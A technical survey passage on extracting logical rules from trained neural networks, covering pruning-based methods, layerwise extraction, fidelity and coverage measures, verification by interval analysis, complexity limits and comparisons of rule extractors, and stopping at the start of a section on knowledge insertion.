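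Training included a penalty that drives many weights toward zero. NeuroRule then looked for links it could remove safely. Let $w$ be the weight from an input bit to a hidden unit, and $v$ the weight from that unit to an output. Removing the link changes the hidden unit's value by at most $|w|$, and so changes the output's weighted sum by at most $|vw|$. The logistic function's slope is never above 1/4, so the output changes by at most $|vw|/4$. For example, if an output is within 0.3 of its target of 0 or 1, a change of less than 0.2 can't move it across 0.5.

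This guarantee covers one link at a time. NeuroRule removed every link that passed the test, or the least important one if none passed, then retrained the network and repeated the process as long as accuracy on the training records stayed above 90%. By the paper's count, the network went from 386 links to 17, with three hidden units, and classified 96.3% of the training records correctly.

NeuroRule next reduced each hidden unit's activations to a few values. It took the first record's activation as the first cluster. Each later activation joined the nearest cluster if it was within a chosen distance, here 0.6, and otherwise started a new one. NeuroRule then replaced every activation with its cluster's average and checked the accuracy. If accuracy falls too far, the method repeats the clustering with a smaller distance. Unit 1 ended up with the values −1, 0 and 1; unit 2 with 0 and 1; and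 unit 3 with −1, 0.24 and 1.

That leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, few enough to list with the network's output for each. Five lead to Group A, and three rules cover them. Under one of these rules, a record belongs to Group A if unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1. Unit 2 is 0 for people under 40 who earn less than 100,000. Unit 3 is −1 for everyone without a commission, among other cases. In this data, only people earning at least 75,000 have no commission, so substituting these conditions into the rule places people under 40 who earn between 75,000 and 100,000 in Group A.

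The final four rules matched the definition of Group A exactly. C4.5rules, a program that derives rules from a decision tree built directly from the data, produced eight rules for Group A and ten for Group B. On new records from eight such problems, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, less accurate on four and equally accurate on one. On a harder problem, only two of NeuroRule's five rules were always right. On 10,000 new records, the other three were right in 78%, 89% and 92% of the cases they covered.

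NeuroRule's rules describe the pruned network rather than the original. Lu and colleagues note that the network was more accurate before pruning, so the two versions must classify some records differently.

If a hidden unit still has too many inputs after pruning, NeuroRule trains a small extra network to predict which cluster the unit's activation falls into, prunes that network and extracts rules from it. Most of the test problems didn't need this step, but a genetics problem with 60 attributes did.

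### Retraining deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the same procedure has to be repeated. DeepRED (2016) first grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, such as "unit 3 is above 0.4", it grows another tree that predicts the test's result from the layer below. When it reaches the inputs, it substitutes the rules from these trees into one another, so that the final rules refer only to inputs. Growing a tree also sets the cut points for the activations, so DeepRED needs no separate clustering step.

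DeepRED recovered every intermediate step from a network that researchers had built by hand, with eight inputs and very few links, to compute parity (whether the number of "on" bits is odd or even). González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, couldn't repeat this with fully connected networks of the same shape that had learned parity through training. Rules extracted from some of the input patterns were right on at most half of the others, which is no better than guessing.

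They therefore tried two kinds of retraining. To make the weights sparse, they removed one link at a time, retrained the network, and restored the link if accuracy fell by more than 1%. They started with links whose neighbors were still mostly in place, so that no unit kept many connections. To make the units nearly binary, they added a penalty that pushed the average absolute value of each unit's output toward 0.99, on a scale from −1 to 1.

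The test set consisted of parity and 19 random logical formulas, each with six to fourteen inputs. All the networks had three hidden layers and reproduced their formulas perfectly before retraining. One formula was

$$(x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_5) \vee (x_2 \wedge \neg x_0 \wedge \neg x_3 \wedge \neg x_4 \wedge \neg x_5).$$

In the original network, DeepRED needed five overlapping conjunctions to describe a single first-layer unit. After both kinds of retraining, every description of a first-layer unit had only one or two premises, such as "$x_1$ and $x_3$", and substitution gave back the formula exactly.

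However, the two aims conflict. Pruning alone removed a large share of the links, but the remaining units took values across the whole range. González and colleagues think that pruning makes each remaining unit encode more of the logic, so it needs several cut points. When they allowed only one cut per unit, at zero, rules from these networks became much less accurate. Networks that went through both steps lost fewer links, but a single cut at zero was enough for them.

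Retraining also helped when DeepRED could use only some of the inputs. With a quarter of them, both kinds of retraining and one cut per unit, its rules did better than C4.5's on the remaining inputs in 16 of 19 comparisons. Without retraining, DeepRED had no significant advantage over C4.5, which does not use the network's hidden layers. Accuracy on parity was still 50% or below.

### How errors build up

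When the rules for individual units are approximate, substitution combines their errors. Suppose we describe hidden unit 1 of the small network as "A" and hidden unit 2 as "B". Each description is wrong for four of the sixteen possible inputs, or 25%. Together they give "A or B", which is wrong for five inputs, or 31%. This is less than the 50% sum because the errors partly overlap and because one unit's error often makes no difference, since the other unit fires anyway.

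*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* keeps such errors apart by testing each layer separately. The rules for a layer receive the network's own values from the layer below, not the values predicted by the lower layer's rules. This measures how well rules can describe each layer, but not the accuracy of the complete chain.

The method searches for the best M-of-N rule for each unit. It first picks a cut point for the unit and for each of its inputs, then sorts the inputs by the size of their weights. It tests only rules that use the inputs with the largest weights, so a unit with $n$ inputs needs roughly $n^2$ tests instead of an exponential number. It then chooses the rule that minimizes the error plus $\beta$ times a measure of the rule's length. A larger $\beta$ favors shorter rules.

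On a small network that rates cars, the rules were right about 90% of the time for units in the first hidden layer and 98.6% for units in the second. Suppose a second-layer rule has three premises, each based on a first-layer rule that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right for only 73% of inputs. Some of these errors will cancel out, but a deep network has many more layers over which they can add up. A more thorough search that wasn't restricted to M-of-N rules raised the first layer's accuracy only to 93.4%.

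The results for image networks depended heavily on the layer. The final layer was easy to describe:

| Images | Rule accuracy, any length | Rule accuracy, short rules ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% | 98.8% |

In the second layer of the digit networks, errors ranged from about 6% to 10%, depending on the network and the length of the rules. The third layer was even harder to describe with rules in two of the three networks, and longer rules didn't solve the problem, probably because many inputs are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. In the remaining network, whose first three layers had been trained as an autoencoder, the third layer was easier, but no rules of any length described the final layer accurately.

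Close agreement between the rules and the network may not extend to unusual inputs. In a further test, the network misclassified all 1,000 digit images that had been slightly altered to mislead it. When M-of-N rules replaced the final layer, 376 of the images were classified correctly. The rules therefore look more robust, but they also disagreed with the network on at least 376 of these images.

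### Stopping at a hidden layer

NeuroLogic avoids long chains of substitution by describing a single hidden layer. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, also object to pruning a network once for all classes, because each class may depend on different units. Their method therefore treats each class separately:

1. In a chosen layer, it finds units that are active for at least 95% of the class's examples and that don't play this role for other classes.
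2. In the layer below, it selects the units that contribute most to them, measured by the average of weight times activation.
3. For each selected unit, it picks the cut point that best separates the class from all others. The unit becomes a yes/no condition.
4. It runs the class's examples through the network and records which conditions hold. Every distinct pattern becomes a conjunction, and the rule for the class joins these conjunctions with "or".

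In a fully connected network, the conditions usually belong to the first hidden layer, so each one states that a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The methods for finding a single unit's premises could rewrite these conditions in terms of individual inputs when there are only a few binary inputs, but the lists of premises would be far too long for an image with hundreds of pixels.

A network that sorts irises into three species, with two hidden layers of 12 units each, had units specific to *setosa* and *virginica* but none specific to *versicolor*. NeuroLogic's rule for *versicolor* is that none of five conditions for the other species holds. The rules classified the flowers with the same pattern of successes and errors as the network.

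The two main tests used much larger networks. One was a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 256 units in each layer, which DeepRED could not process when Geng and colleagues tried it. The network classified 97.64% of new images correctly, and NeuroLogic's rules classified 89.38% correctly. The rules give an answer only if an image fits exactly one class, so some of the gap may come from images they left unclassified. The rules are also hard to read, averaging 1,636 conjunctions per digit even after rare patterns were removed. Replacing the hidden conditions with comparisons between an image and simple templates lowered accuracy to 83.44%.

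The other was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. NeuroLogic used only its final layer, with 15 conditions and an average of 236 conjunctions per class. The rules were right in 71.27% of cases, compared with 76.13% for the network.

To express these conditions in ordinary words, Geng and colleagues found the region of an image that seemed to activate a unit, covered it, and checked whether the condition still held. A person then looked at the regions from several images and named what they had in common. One resulting rule for the English springer, a breed of dog, is "nose, ears and legs". It correctly described all 892 springer images, and a similar rule correctly described 779 of 904 garbage trucks.

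But every breed of dog has a nose, ears and legs. If the rule distinguishes springers from other dogs, the conditions inside the network must be narrower than the words used to name them. The accuracy of the original conditions therefore doesn't carry over to the rule in words.

### Tracing activations and growing trees

Another method follows one input at a time through the layers. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, run an input through the network and multiply each activation by the weight of the link that carries it. Starting from the output, they keep only the links whose product is large enough to matter. The units at the end of these links become steps in a decision path, and they expand each step into a smaller path through the layer below. They repeat this for many inputs and join the paths into a decision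 tree.

With 0/1 inputs, this procedure never counts an absent value as relevant, no matter how much its presence would have changed the result. In the small network, when only A is on, A contributes 2 to hidden unit 1. D is off, so it contributes −2 × 0 = 0 and the trace drops it. The resulting path is "if A, then yes", without "not D". Coding "off" as −1 instead of 0 solves the problem here, because an absent D then contributes a positive amount.

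Seidel and Borghoff explain the method with small networks, one of which classifies landscapes by altitude, temperature and humidity. They also built a proof-of-concept prototype that can handle larger networks, including convolutional ones. The tree extracted from a larger network isn't necessarily equivalent to it, since the result depends on which contributions count as large enough.

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) again uses decision trees between layers, much as DeepRED does. It uses C5.0, a successor to C4.5, and writes the rules as a logic program. The intermediate rules stay in the program, so a user can trace an answer back through the hidden units.

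Their worked example is a network with two hidden layers that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is on. The rules form a chain:

- The output is 0 if a certain second-layer unit is at most −0.372. Otherwise it is 1.
- That unit is at most −0.372 if a certain first-layer unit is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 if both bits are off, and above 0.746 if both are on.

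Substitution gives the correct result, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 otherwise. The first-layer unit needs two cut points rather than a single on/off cut because its value rises with the number of bits that are on, and XOR is 1 only in the middle of that range, when exactly one bit is on.

The word "otherwise" in the chain means that the program treats a condition as false if no rule proves it true. This saves writing separate rules for the opposite case, but a missing rule has the same effect as evidence against the condition, and the resulting error can spread to the output.

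Trieu and Son tested the system on two artificial datasets with ten numerical features. In the first, the answer was the XOR of the first two features after rounding. The best rules were right in 94% of cases and their network in 96.3%. In the second, the answer also depended on the third feature, and the figures were 83.4% and 91.9%. A decision tree learned directly from the data was right in 84.4% of cases on the first dataset and 52.3% on the second, so the networks clearly helped. ECLAIRE, an earlier method that also works layer by layer, was less consistent. In one comparison its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5%, depending on how Trieu and Son divided the data.

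These networks were small. The first experiment used a single hidden layer with at most 128 units, so it hardly tested whether errors build up through many layers. In the harder problem, the rules suggested that only a few hidden units mattered. A new network with ten hidden units was about as accurate as the original with 128, and so were its rules.

Both NeuroLogic's and xDNN(ASP)'s results compare two accuracies, which doesn't show how often the rules and the network give the same answer. Trieu and Son do report "fidelity", but they define it as a ratio of accuracies. If both figures refer to the same inputs, they only put limits on the real agreement:

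| Method and task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic, digits | 97.6% | 89.4% | 87.0–91.7% |
| NeuroLogic, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 47.4–95.1% |
| xDNN(ASP), two features | 96.3% | 94.0% | 90.3–97.7% |
| xDNN(ASP), three features | 91.9% | 83.4% | 75.3–91.5% |

The lower limit applies if the rules and the network are never both wrong on the same input. For ResNet-50 the range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from the two accuracies about how often the rules and the network agree.

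### Whether a hidden unit has one nameable meaning

Complete substitution removes the hidden units from the final rules, so they don't need names. When the rules stop at a hidden layer, as they do for ResNet-50, that layer's units do need names. Geng and colleagues describe one ResNet-50 unit as responding to surroundings, such as the sky behind a church or the road beside a garbage truck, but elsewhere they describe the same unit as responding to the truck's body.

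A unit may also mean different things at the two ends of its range. In the retrained network for the formula with $x_0$ to $x_5$, one second-layer unit was close to 1 when one of the two conjunctions held and close to −1 when the other did. A single name for this unit would be misleading.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main meaning if we consider their two ends, which he calls poles, separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary.

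Cammarata's argument rests partly on a new reading of old examples. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as evidence that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He believes such neurons start with one pattern and add related ones during training. A language neuron, for example, may first respond to "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself".

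Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. thezvi points out that the 1.7% is not directly comparable to the 90% for Qwen3-32B.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He thinks several of the examples still look like neurons with more than one meaning. He also worries that even if we understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that we understand all of it.

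The disagreement is partly about what it takes for a unit to have "one meaning". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria: the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Cammarata's evidence seems strongest for coherent inputs and short descriptions. A rule needs reliable detection, because its premise has to be true exactly when the unit is active.

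Nanda's worry about completeness applies even to a simple unit like hidden unit 1 of the small network. It fires in six of the twenty rows, and A is on in all six. Anyone naming the unit from these rows would call it the A unit and leave out D.

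## Checking the rules against the network

The rules mined from the twenty rows are "if A, then yes" and "if B and C, then yes", and the answer is "no" when neither applies. They agree with the network on every row. The small network has only sixteen possible inputs, so we can also check all of them, and the rules disagree with the network on three.

| Bits on | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | yes | no |
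| A, B, D | yes | no |
| A, C, D | yes | no |

The rules therefore have a fidelity of 100% on the data but only 13/16, or 81%, on all 16 possible inputs. In each failure D cancels A, so adding the premise "not D" to the first rule corrects all three errors. When all four bits are on, the answer is still yes because the rule for B and C applies.

### What to measure

Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network, depends on how we weight the inputs. The mined rules agree with the network on all twenty rows and on 81% of the sixteen possible inputs. If we draw each bit independently, with the same chance of being on as in the rows (30% for A, 45% for B and for C, 15% for D), they agree 96% of the time.

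Even a fidelity figure computed over all inputs leaves out a lot. The table compares four sets of rules that give the conditions for yes and answer no otherwise.

| Rules for yes | Fidelity, 20 rows | Fidelity, 16 inputs | Rules | Premises in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always yes | 60% | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| A; B and C | 100% | 81% | 2 | 3 |
| A and not D; B and C | 100% | 100% | 2 | 4 |
| one full rule per yes-input | 100% | 100% | 7 | 28 |

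The last three rule sets have the same fidelity on the rows, and the last two also have the same fidelity on all inputs. "Always yes" scores best on the number and length of rules, even though it ignores the input. It is still a useful baseline because it shows that a rule set can reach 60% fidelity on these rows without any knowledge of the network.

Accuracy can rise while fidelity falls. *Making Black-Box Neural Networks Explainable through Rule-set Evolution* (September 2026) reports that on three clinical benchmarks, the rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar kinds of data but more accurate on data of an unfamiliar kind, where they must therefore disagree with the network in some cases. The paper's method is also called NeuroRule but has nothing else in common with the 1990s method.

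Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. A default answer hides gaps in the rules, so it is best left out when measuring coverage. The repaired rules for yes apply to seven of the sixteen inputs, and the default handles the other nine. Adding the four minimal rules for no raises coverage to 100%.

*Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (Tekin, 2026) shows how much coverage can matter. Anchors, a method that finds rules for individual decisions, had a fidelity of 96.3% on the test cases it covered, but it covered only 22.8% of all test cases. It therefore gave an answer that matched the model's in about 22% of all test cases (96.3% × 22.8%).

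Some papers already include this correction in their fidelity figures. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, divide the number of matching answers by the total number of inputs, so an input that no rule covers lowers the score. Their figures are not directly comparable with Tekin's.

Rules can also conflict. "If A, then yes" and "if D and not B, then no" both apply when only A and D are on, so at least one of them must be false. Overlapping rules don't conflict if they give the same answer, as "A and not D" and "B and C" do when A, B and C are on and D is off.

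Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they leave at most one possible output for each input. With real-valued inputs and outputs, a finite set of ordinary or M-of-N rules for a ReLU network can have both properties only if the network's output is the same for every input. If the output varies, one can change it slightly in a region where it slopes without breaking any rule. This limit doesn't apply to networks with binary inputs and a yes/no answer, which always have a complete list of rules.

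Finally, we can retrain the network from different starting weights, extract the rules again, and compare which rules recur and how often the rule sets give the same answer. Comparing only the number of rules can miss changes in the rules themselves.

Rules can be stable without being faithful. When bit E always accompanies A in the data, hidden unit 1 has three possible conditions, and the exact rules for the three corresponding networks contain "A and not D", "E and not D", and "A and E and not D", respectively. Mining the rows gives the same rules for all three networks, "if A" and "if E", and both are false for every network. The network that uses A and the one that uses E agree on only 26 of the 32 inputs, so perfectly faithful rules for them would also agree on only 26.

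Trieu and Son tested five designs of their network. All five had an accuracy of over 95%, and the accuracy of the extracted rules ranged from 92.6% to 94%. Trieu and Son also counted how often each input feature appears in the rules from each of five training runs, which is a simple way to check whether the rules keep relying on the same features.

### Sampling the input space

With 20 independent bits there are about a million inputs, which a computer can run through a small network quickly. With 228 bits one has to sample. If the rules and the network disagree on a share $p$ of the inputs, the chance that $n$ random inputs reveal no disagreement is

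$$(1-p)^n.$$

For the mined rules $p$ is 3/16, so the probability of finding no disagreement is about 13% with ten random inputs and under 2% with twenty. If we test $n$ random inputs and find no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is below roughly $3/n$. For three thousand inputs, that bound is about 0.1%.

That bound does not rule out rare exceptions. If the network gives a different answer only when thirty particular bits are on, about one random input in a billion will trigger the exception, and sampling will almost certainly miss it.

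It is more efficient to test each rule separately, holding its premises fixed and varying the other inputs. With A held on, three of the eight remaining combinations refute "if A, then yes", so five random inputs have about a 90% chance of including a counterexample. The gain is even larger for a rule with many premises, because random inputs chosen without this restriction rarely satisfy all of them.

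Each one-hot attribute should be randomized as a whole, not bit by bit. How to choose its value depends on the purpose. Vilone and Longo describe the two common methods. REFNE, one of the extractors they tested, picks values at random from each attribute's range, while TREPAN follows the frequencies in the data. TREPAN's inputs look more like real records, but they include fewer of the rare combinations that expose a missing premise.

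### Validity interval analysis

Sampling can refute a rule but can't prove it. Thrun's validity interval analysis can, because it works with whole ranges of values instead of individual inputs. It assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval that must contain its value. The rule's premises fix some inputs, and the other inputs can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.
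2. Restrict the output to the opposite of the rule's conclusion.
3. In the forward phase, use the intervals in one layer to find the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer can have, and narrow that unit's interval accordingly.
4. In the backward phase, use the intervals in a layer to find which values in the layer below are still possible, and narrow those intervals.
5. Repeat both phases for all layers. If no possible values remain, the assumption was false and the rule is proved. If the intervals stop shrinking first, the rule remains unproved.

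Thrun finds the lowest and highest values with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. This requires first inverting the activation function to turn a limit on a unit's output into a limit on its weighted sum.

To check the rule "if A, then yes", we set A to 1, let B, C and D range from 0 to 1, and assume that the small network outputs no. Both hidden units must then be inactive. For hidden unit 1, this means $2 - 2D \leq 1$, so D must be at least 0.5. For hidden unit 2, it means $2B + 2C \leq 3$, so B and C can each take any value from 0 to 1 as long as their sum is at most 1.5. There is no contradiction, so the rule remains unproved. But since D is a bit, it must be 1 for the network to output no, so the missing premise is "not D".

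If we add "not D", hidden unit 1 has a sum of 2 and must fire, which contradicts the assumption. This proves "if A and not D, then yes". For "if B and C, then yes", the sum at hidden unit 2 is 4, which again gives a contradiction.

The method never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one. Thrun attributes this to treating each layer of weights separately, which makes the narrowing overly cautious. It can also happen with binary inputs because the intervals allow fractions. Suppose one hidden unit fires when $2X - 2Y > 1$, another fires when $2X + 2Y > 3$, and the output is yes when either fires. The rule "if X, then yes" is true for every binary input. But when X is 1 and Y is exactly 0.5, neither unit fires, so the analysis finds no contradiction. Checking Y = 0 and Y = 1 separately proves the rule, because each case leads to a contradiction.

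Thrun describes two ways to find rules worth testing. The first starts with a single input, whose answer is known, and widens its intervals as long as the proof succeeds. The second starts with a very general rule, such as "everything is in this class", and splits it into narrower rules whenever the proof fails.

Thrun tried the widening approach on a network that modeled a robot arm and had to distinguish safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule used only two of ten possible limits on the joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. Covering the rest took far more rules:

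| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The later rules described small regions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Joint angles are continuous and this boundary is curved, so no finite number of such rules can cover every position. A finite set of rules can cover all binary inputs, though the set can still be very large. Each proof also requires many rounds of linear programming, so a broad search is slow.

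### Exact conversion with NN2Rules

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules converts the network itself into rules instead of guessing a rule and then testing it. The inputs must be categorical attributes that each take exactly one value, and the output must be yes/no. The hidden units can be ReLU or sigmoid (logistic), but the method treats each sigmoid unit's output as either on or off, so the conversion of a sigmoid network is only as exact as that approximation.

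A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. NN2Rules lists the conditions for each case and the resulting formula, then combines these lists layer by layer.

In the tomato network, both hidden units give 0 for yellow tomatoes and $m + g$ for red ones, where $m$ and $g$ stand for medium and big. The sum for a red tomato is therefore $2m + 2g$, which exceeds the threshold of 1 if the tomato is medium or big. NN2Rules produces one rule for each of these sizes.

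Lal and Mithal tested the method on four datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. They compared the full list of rules for yes with a shorter list that kept only the rules that matched at least one training example.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity on the network's errors, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
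| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have a fidelity of 100%, but a network with only nine hidden units produced 12,802 rules. The short lists, pruned from the full ones, are easier to read, and Lal and Mithal consider the pruning safe. But on Nursery, the short list matches the network on 98.5% of all test cases and on barely half of those the network gets wrong, so it is little help in finding the network's faults.

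All four input spaces are also small enough to test every input on the network, so the advantage of NN2Rules on these datasets is that its list of rules is shorter than a table of every input and the network's output.

The list could often be shorter still. To combine rules quickly, NN2Rules requires every rule to fix the attributes in a set order, without skipping any. If this order is A, B, C, D, the small network's two rules for yes turn into at least five:

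- A, B, C
- A, B, not C, not D
- A, not B, C, not D
- A, not B, not C, not D
- not A, B, C

Together the rules have 18 premises instead of four. Putting D right after A reduces the list to four rules. Lal and Mithal call this problem fragmentation and leave choosing a better order to future work.

### How hard exact checking can be

Every exact method so far becomes slow, produces very long lists or misses some true rules. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) explain why it is hard to do better in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They studied how the time needed to answer certain questions about yes/no classifiers with binary inputs grows with the size of the model. In the table, "easy" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

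| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these premises fix the answer? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Can at most $k$ premises fix this input's answer? | NP-complete | easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can at most $k$ flips change this input's answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| How many inputs that meet these premises give yes? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

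The first row is about checking a rule. "coNP-complete" means that a single counterexample can refute a false rule, but a true rule may have no short proof. Finding the shortest rule for a given input is harder still, because it requires searching through possible sets of premises and checking each set against all settings of the other bits. Both tasks are easy for a single unit, so sorting its inputs by weight was enough.

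Multilayer perceptrons are hard to check because they can represent any logical formula. With inputs of 0 or 1, the ReLU unit $\max(0, 1-x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0, x+y-1)$ computes "$x$ and $y$". Checking the rule "always yes" against a network built from a formula means deciding whether the formula is true for every combination of inputs, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

Wurm also proves that checking rules is coNP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for Boolean networks, whose units are step functions with weights of −1, 0 or 1. But in the Boolean case, the proof puts the difficult formula in the rule's condition, so it works with any network. Barceló and colleagues' result is more relevant to extraction because it applies even when the condition is just a list of bits that are on or off.

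If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method makes checking easy in this sense for every rule and every multilayer perceptron. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may be much easier to check. It also describes how checking time grows with the size of the network, so it doesn't rule out a quick check of a network with four inputs, or even twenty. Having few layers doesn't by itself make checking easy, because the hardness results hold even for a small, fixed number of layers. Whether an exhaustive check is practical depends on the number of possible inputs.

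The last row of the table also applies to fidelity. The fidelity of "always yes" over all inputs is the share of inputs for which the network outputs yes, so calculating it exactly means counting those inputs. Estimating it takes much less computation. About 10,000 random inputs give the fidelity to within one percentage point, 95% of the time, however many input bits the network has.

### Comparisons of rule extractors

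In 2021, Vilone and Longo compared five extractors on 15 public datasets, using a network with two hidden layers for each dataset. All five extractors treat the network as a black box. Besides TREPAN, they tested C4.5Rule-PANE, which trains the C4.5 rule learner on the network's outputs for real and random inputs, and REFNE, which looks for single attribute values, then pairs and triples, that go with only one class. The other two were RxREN, which removes inputs one at a time to see which matter, and RxNCM, a modified version of RxREN.

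Vilone and Longo scored the rules on eight measures: fidelity, accuracy, coverage, the number of rules, their average length, the share of classes that the rules can predict, the overlap between rules, and robustness, or how rarely a little noise in the inputs changes the rules' answers. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets, but it needed between 397 and 150,534 rules, averaging 9 to 21 premises each. They found no consistent winner when they ranked the methods on all eight measures together.

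Connect 4 is the only one of the 15 datasets whose attributes are all categorical. The task is to predict whether the first player will win, lose or draw from a given position. Every method's rules covered all positions in this dataset.

| Extractor | Fidelity | Rules | Average premises per rule | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 77.9% | 7,115 | 18.8 | 3 of 3 |
| RxNCM | 76.1% | 2 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
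| TREPAN | 75.7% | 9 | 4.0 | 3 of 3 |
| RxREN | 22.3% | 7 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| REFNE | 2.3% | 3 | 3.0 | 1 of 3 |

RxNCM's rules are very short, but they predict the same outcome for every position. They agree with the network on 76.1% of positions only because the network gives that outcome 76.1% of the time. TREPAN does slightly worse than this constant answer, and C4.5Rule-PANE's 7,115 rules improve on it by less than two percentage points. REFNE's rules cover every position but almost always give a different answer from the network.

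On a chess dataset, REFNE found no rules, and its fidelity and coverage were zero. It still received a perfect score for robustness, because there were no answers for added noise to change. An empty list also has the fewest and shortest rules, and no overlap.

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compared six extractors on eight datasets and repeated the experiment 100 times. They kept four of the methods from 2021 and added an ordinary decision tree and their own method, CORTEX, a decision tree that gives more weight to mistakes on rare classes. The clearest results come from Mushroom, whose attributes are all categorical:

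| Extractor | Fidelity | Average number of rules | Average premises per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 100% | 1,575 | 11.2 |
| Decision tree | 100% | 16 | 4.6 |
| CORTEX | 99.9% | 10 | 3.6 |
| RxREN | 48.5% | 2 | 1.1 |

REFNE again found no rules. Among the other methods, a fidelity of almost 100% took anywhere from 10 rules to more than 1,500. CORTEX's rule count also varied least among the three most faithful methods, with a standard deviation of about one rule across the 100 runs, compared with 2.6 for the decision tree and 175 for C4.5Rule-PANE.

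These fidelity figures are probably too high, because Kopanja and colleagues built the rules from the network's predictions on the test data and appear to have measured fidelity on the same data. The ordinary decision tree scored exactly 100% on all eight datasets, which a tree can do by memorizing the predictions.

Their rule counts for TREPAN also look wrong. On every dataset, the average is between 1,505 and 1,530 and the standard deviation is about 885. A counter that nobody reset between runs would produce this pattern, so TREPAN's real rule sets may have been quite small.

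In a June 2026 comparison, Tekin measured fidelity on data not used to extract the rules. The comparison covered 13 datasets and four families of models, including multilayer perceptrons. On the 12 classification datasets, decision trees matched the models' predictions in 90.0% of cases and Tekin's own fuzzy rules did so in 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the fuzzy method needed 176 rules on average, while the trees had about 17 leaves, each equivalent to one rule. An average of 27 fuzzy rules applied to each case, so even a single decision takes some effort to follow.

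A fast method can also produce inaccurate rules. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) compares the NeuroLogic method with three others, including the tree learner C5.0. On a dataset based on XOR, C5.0 extracted rules in 0.1 seconds, but they were right only about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity on the data, failures elsewhere | The data lacks the combinations that would expose a missing premise, such as A with D. | Hold each rule's premises fixed and vary the other inputs. Look for bits that cancel the answer. |
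| Many near-duplicate rules | The method fixes attributes in a set order, or spells out an M-of-N condition as separate rules. | Remove unnecessary premises, change the order, or allow M-of-N rules. |
| Conflicting rules | The method examines each input separately, as RxREN and RxNCM do, or errors build up from layer to layer. | Find an input to which both rules apply and query the network. Its answer shows which rule is false. |
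| Inputs that no rule covers | The method limits the number of premises (REFNE allows three), requires a minimum support, or drops rules without training examples. | Relax the limit, or query the network directly for these inputs. |

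## Extraction after training compared with inserting knowledge

Extracted rules are meant to describe the network, so they have to change when a check finds an error in them. In knowledge insertion, the rules come first and the network has to fit them.

Insertion, which Ciatto and colleagues call injection, makes a predictor compute its answers from given symbolic knowledge, such as rules, or keeps its answers consistent with that knowledge. Their systematic review covers 132 extraction methods and 117 insertion methods.

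Extraction methods are grouped mainly by whether they look inside the network. Insertion methods either encode the rules as numerical inputs to the network or change the network's structure or training.

### What each direction guarantees

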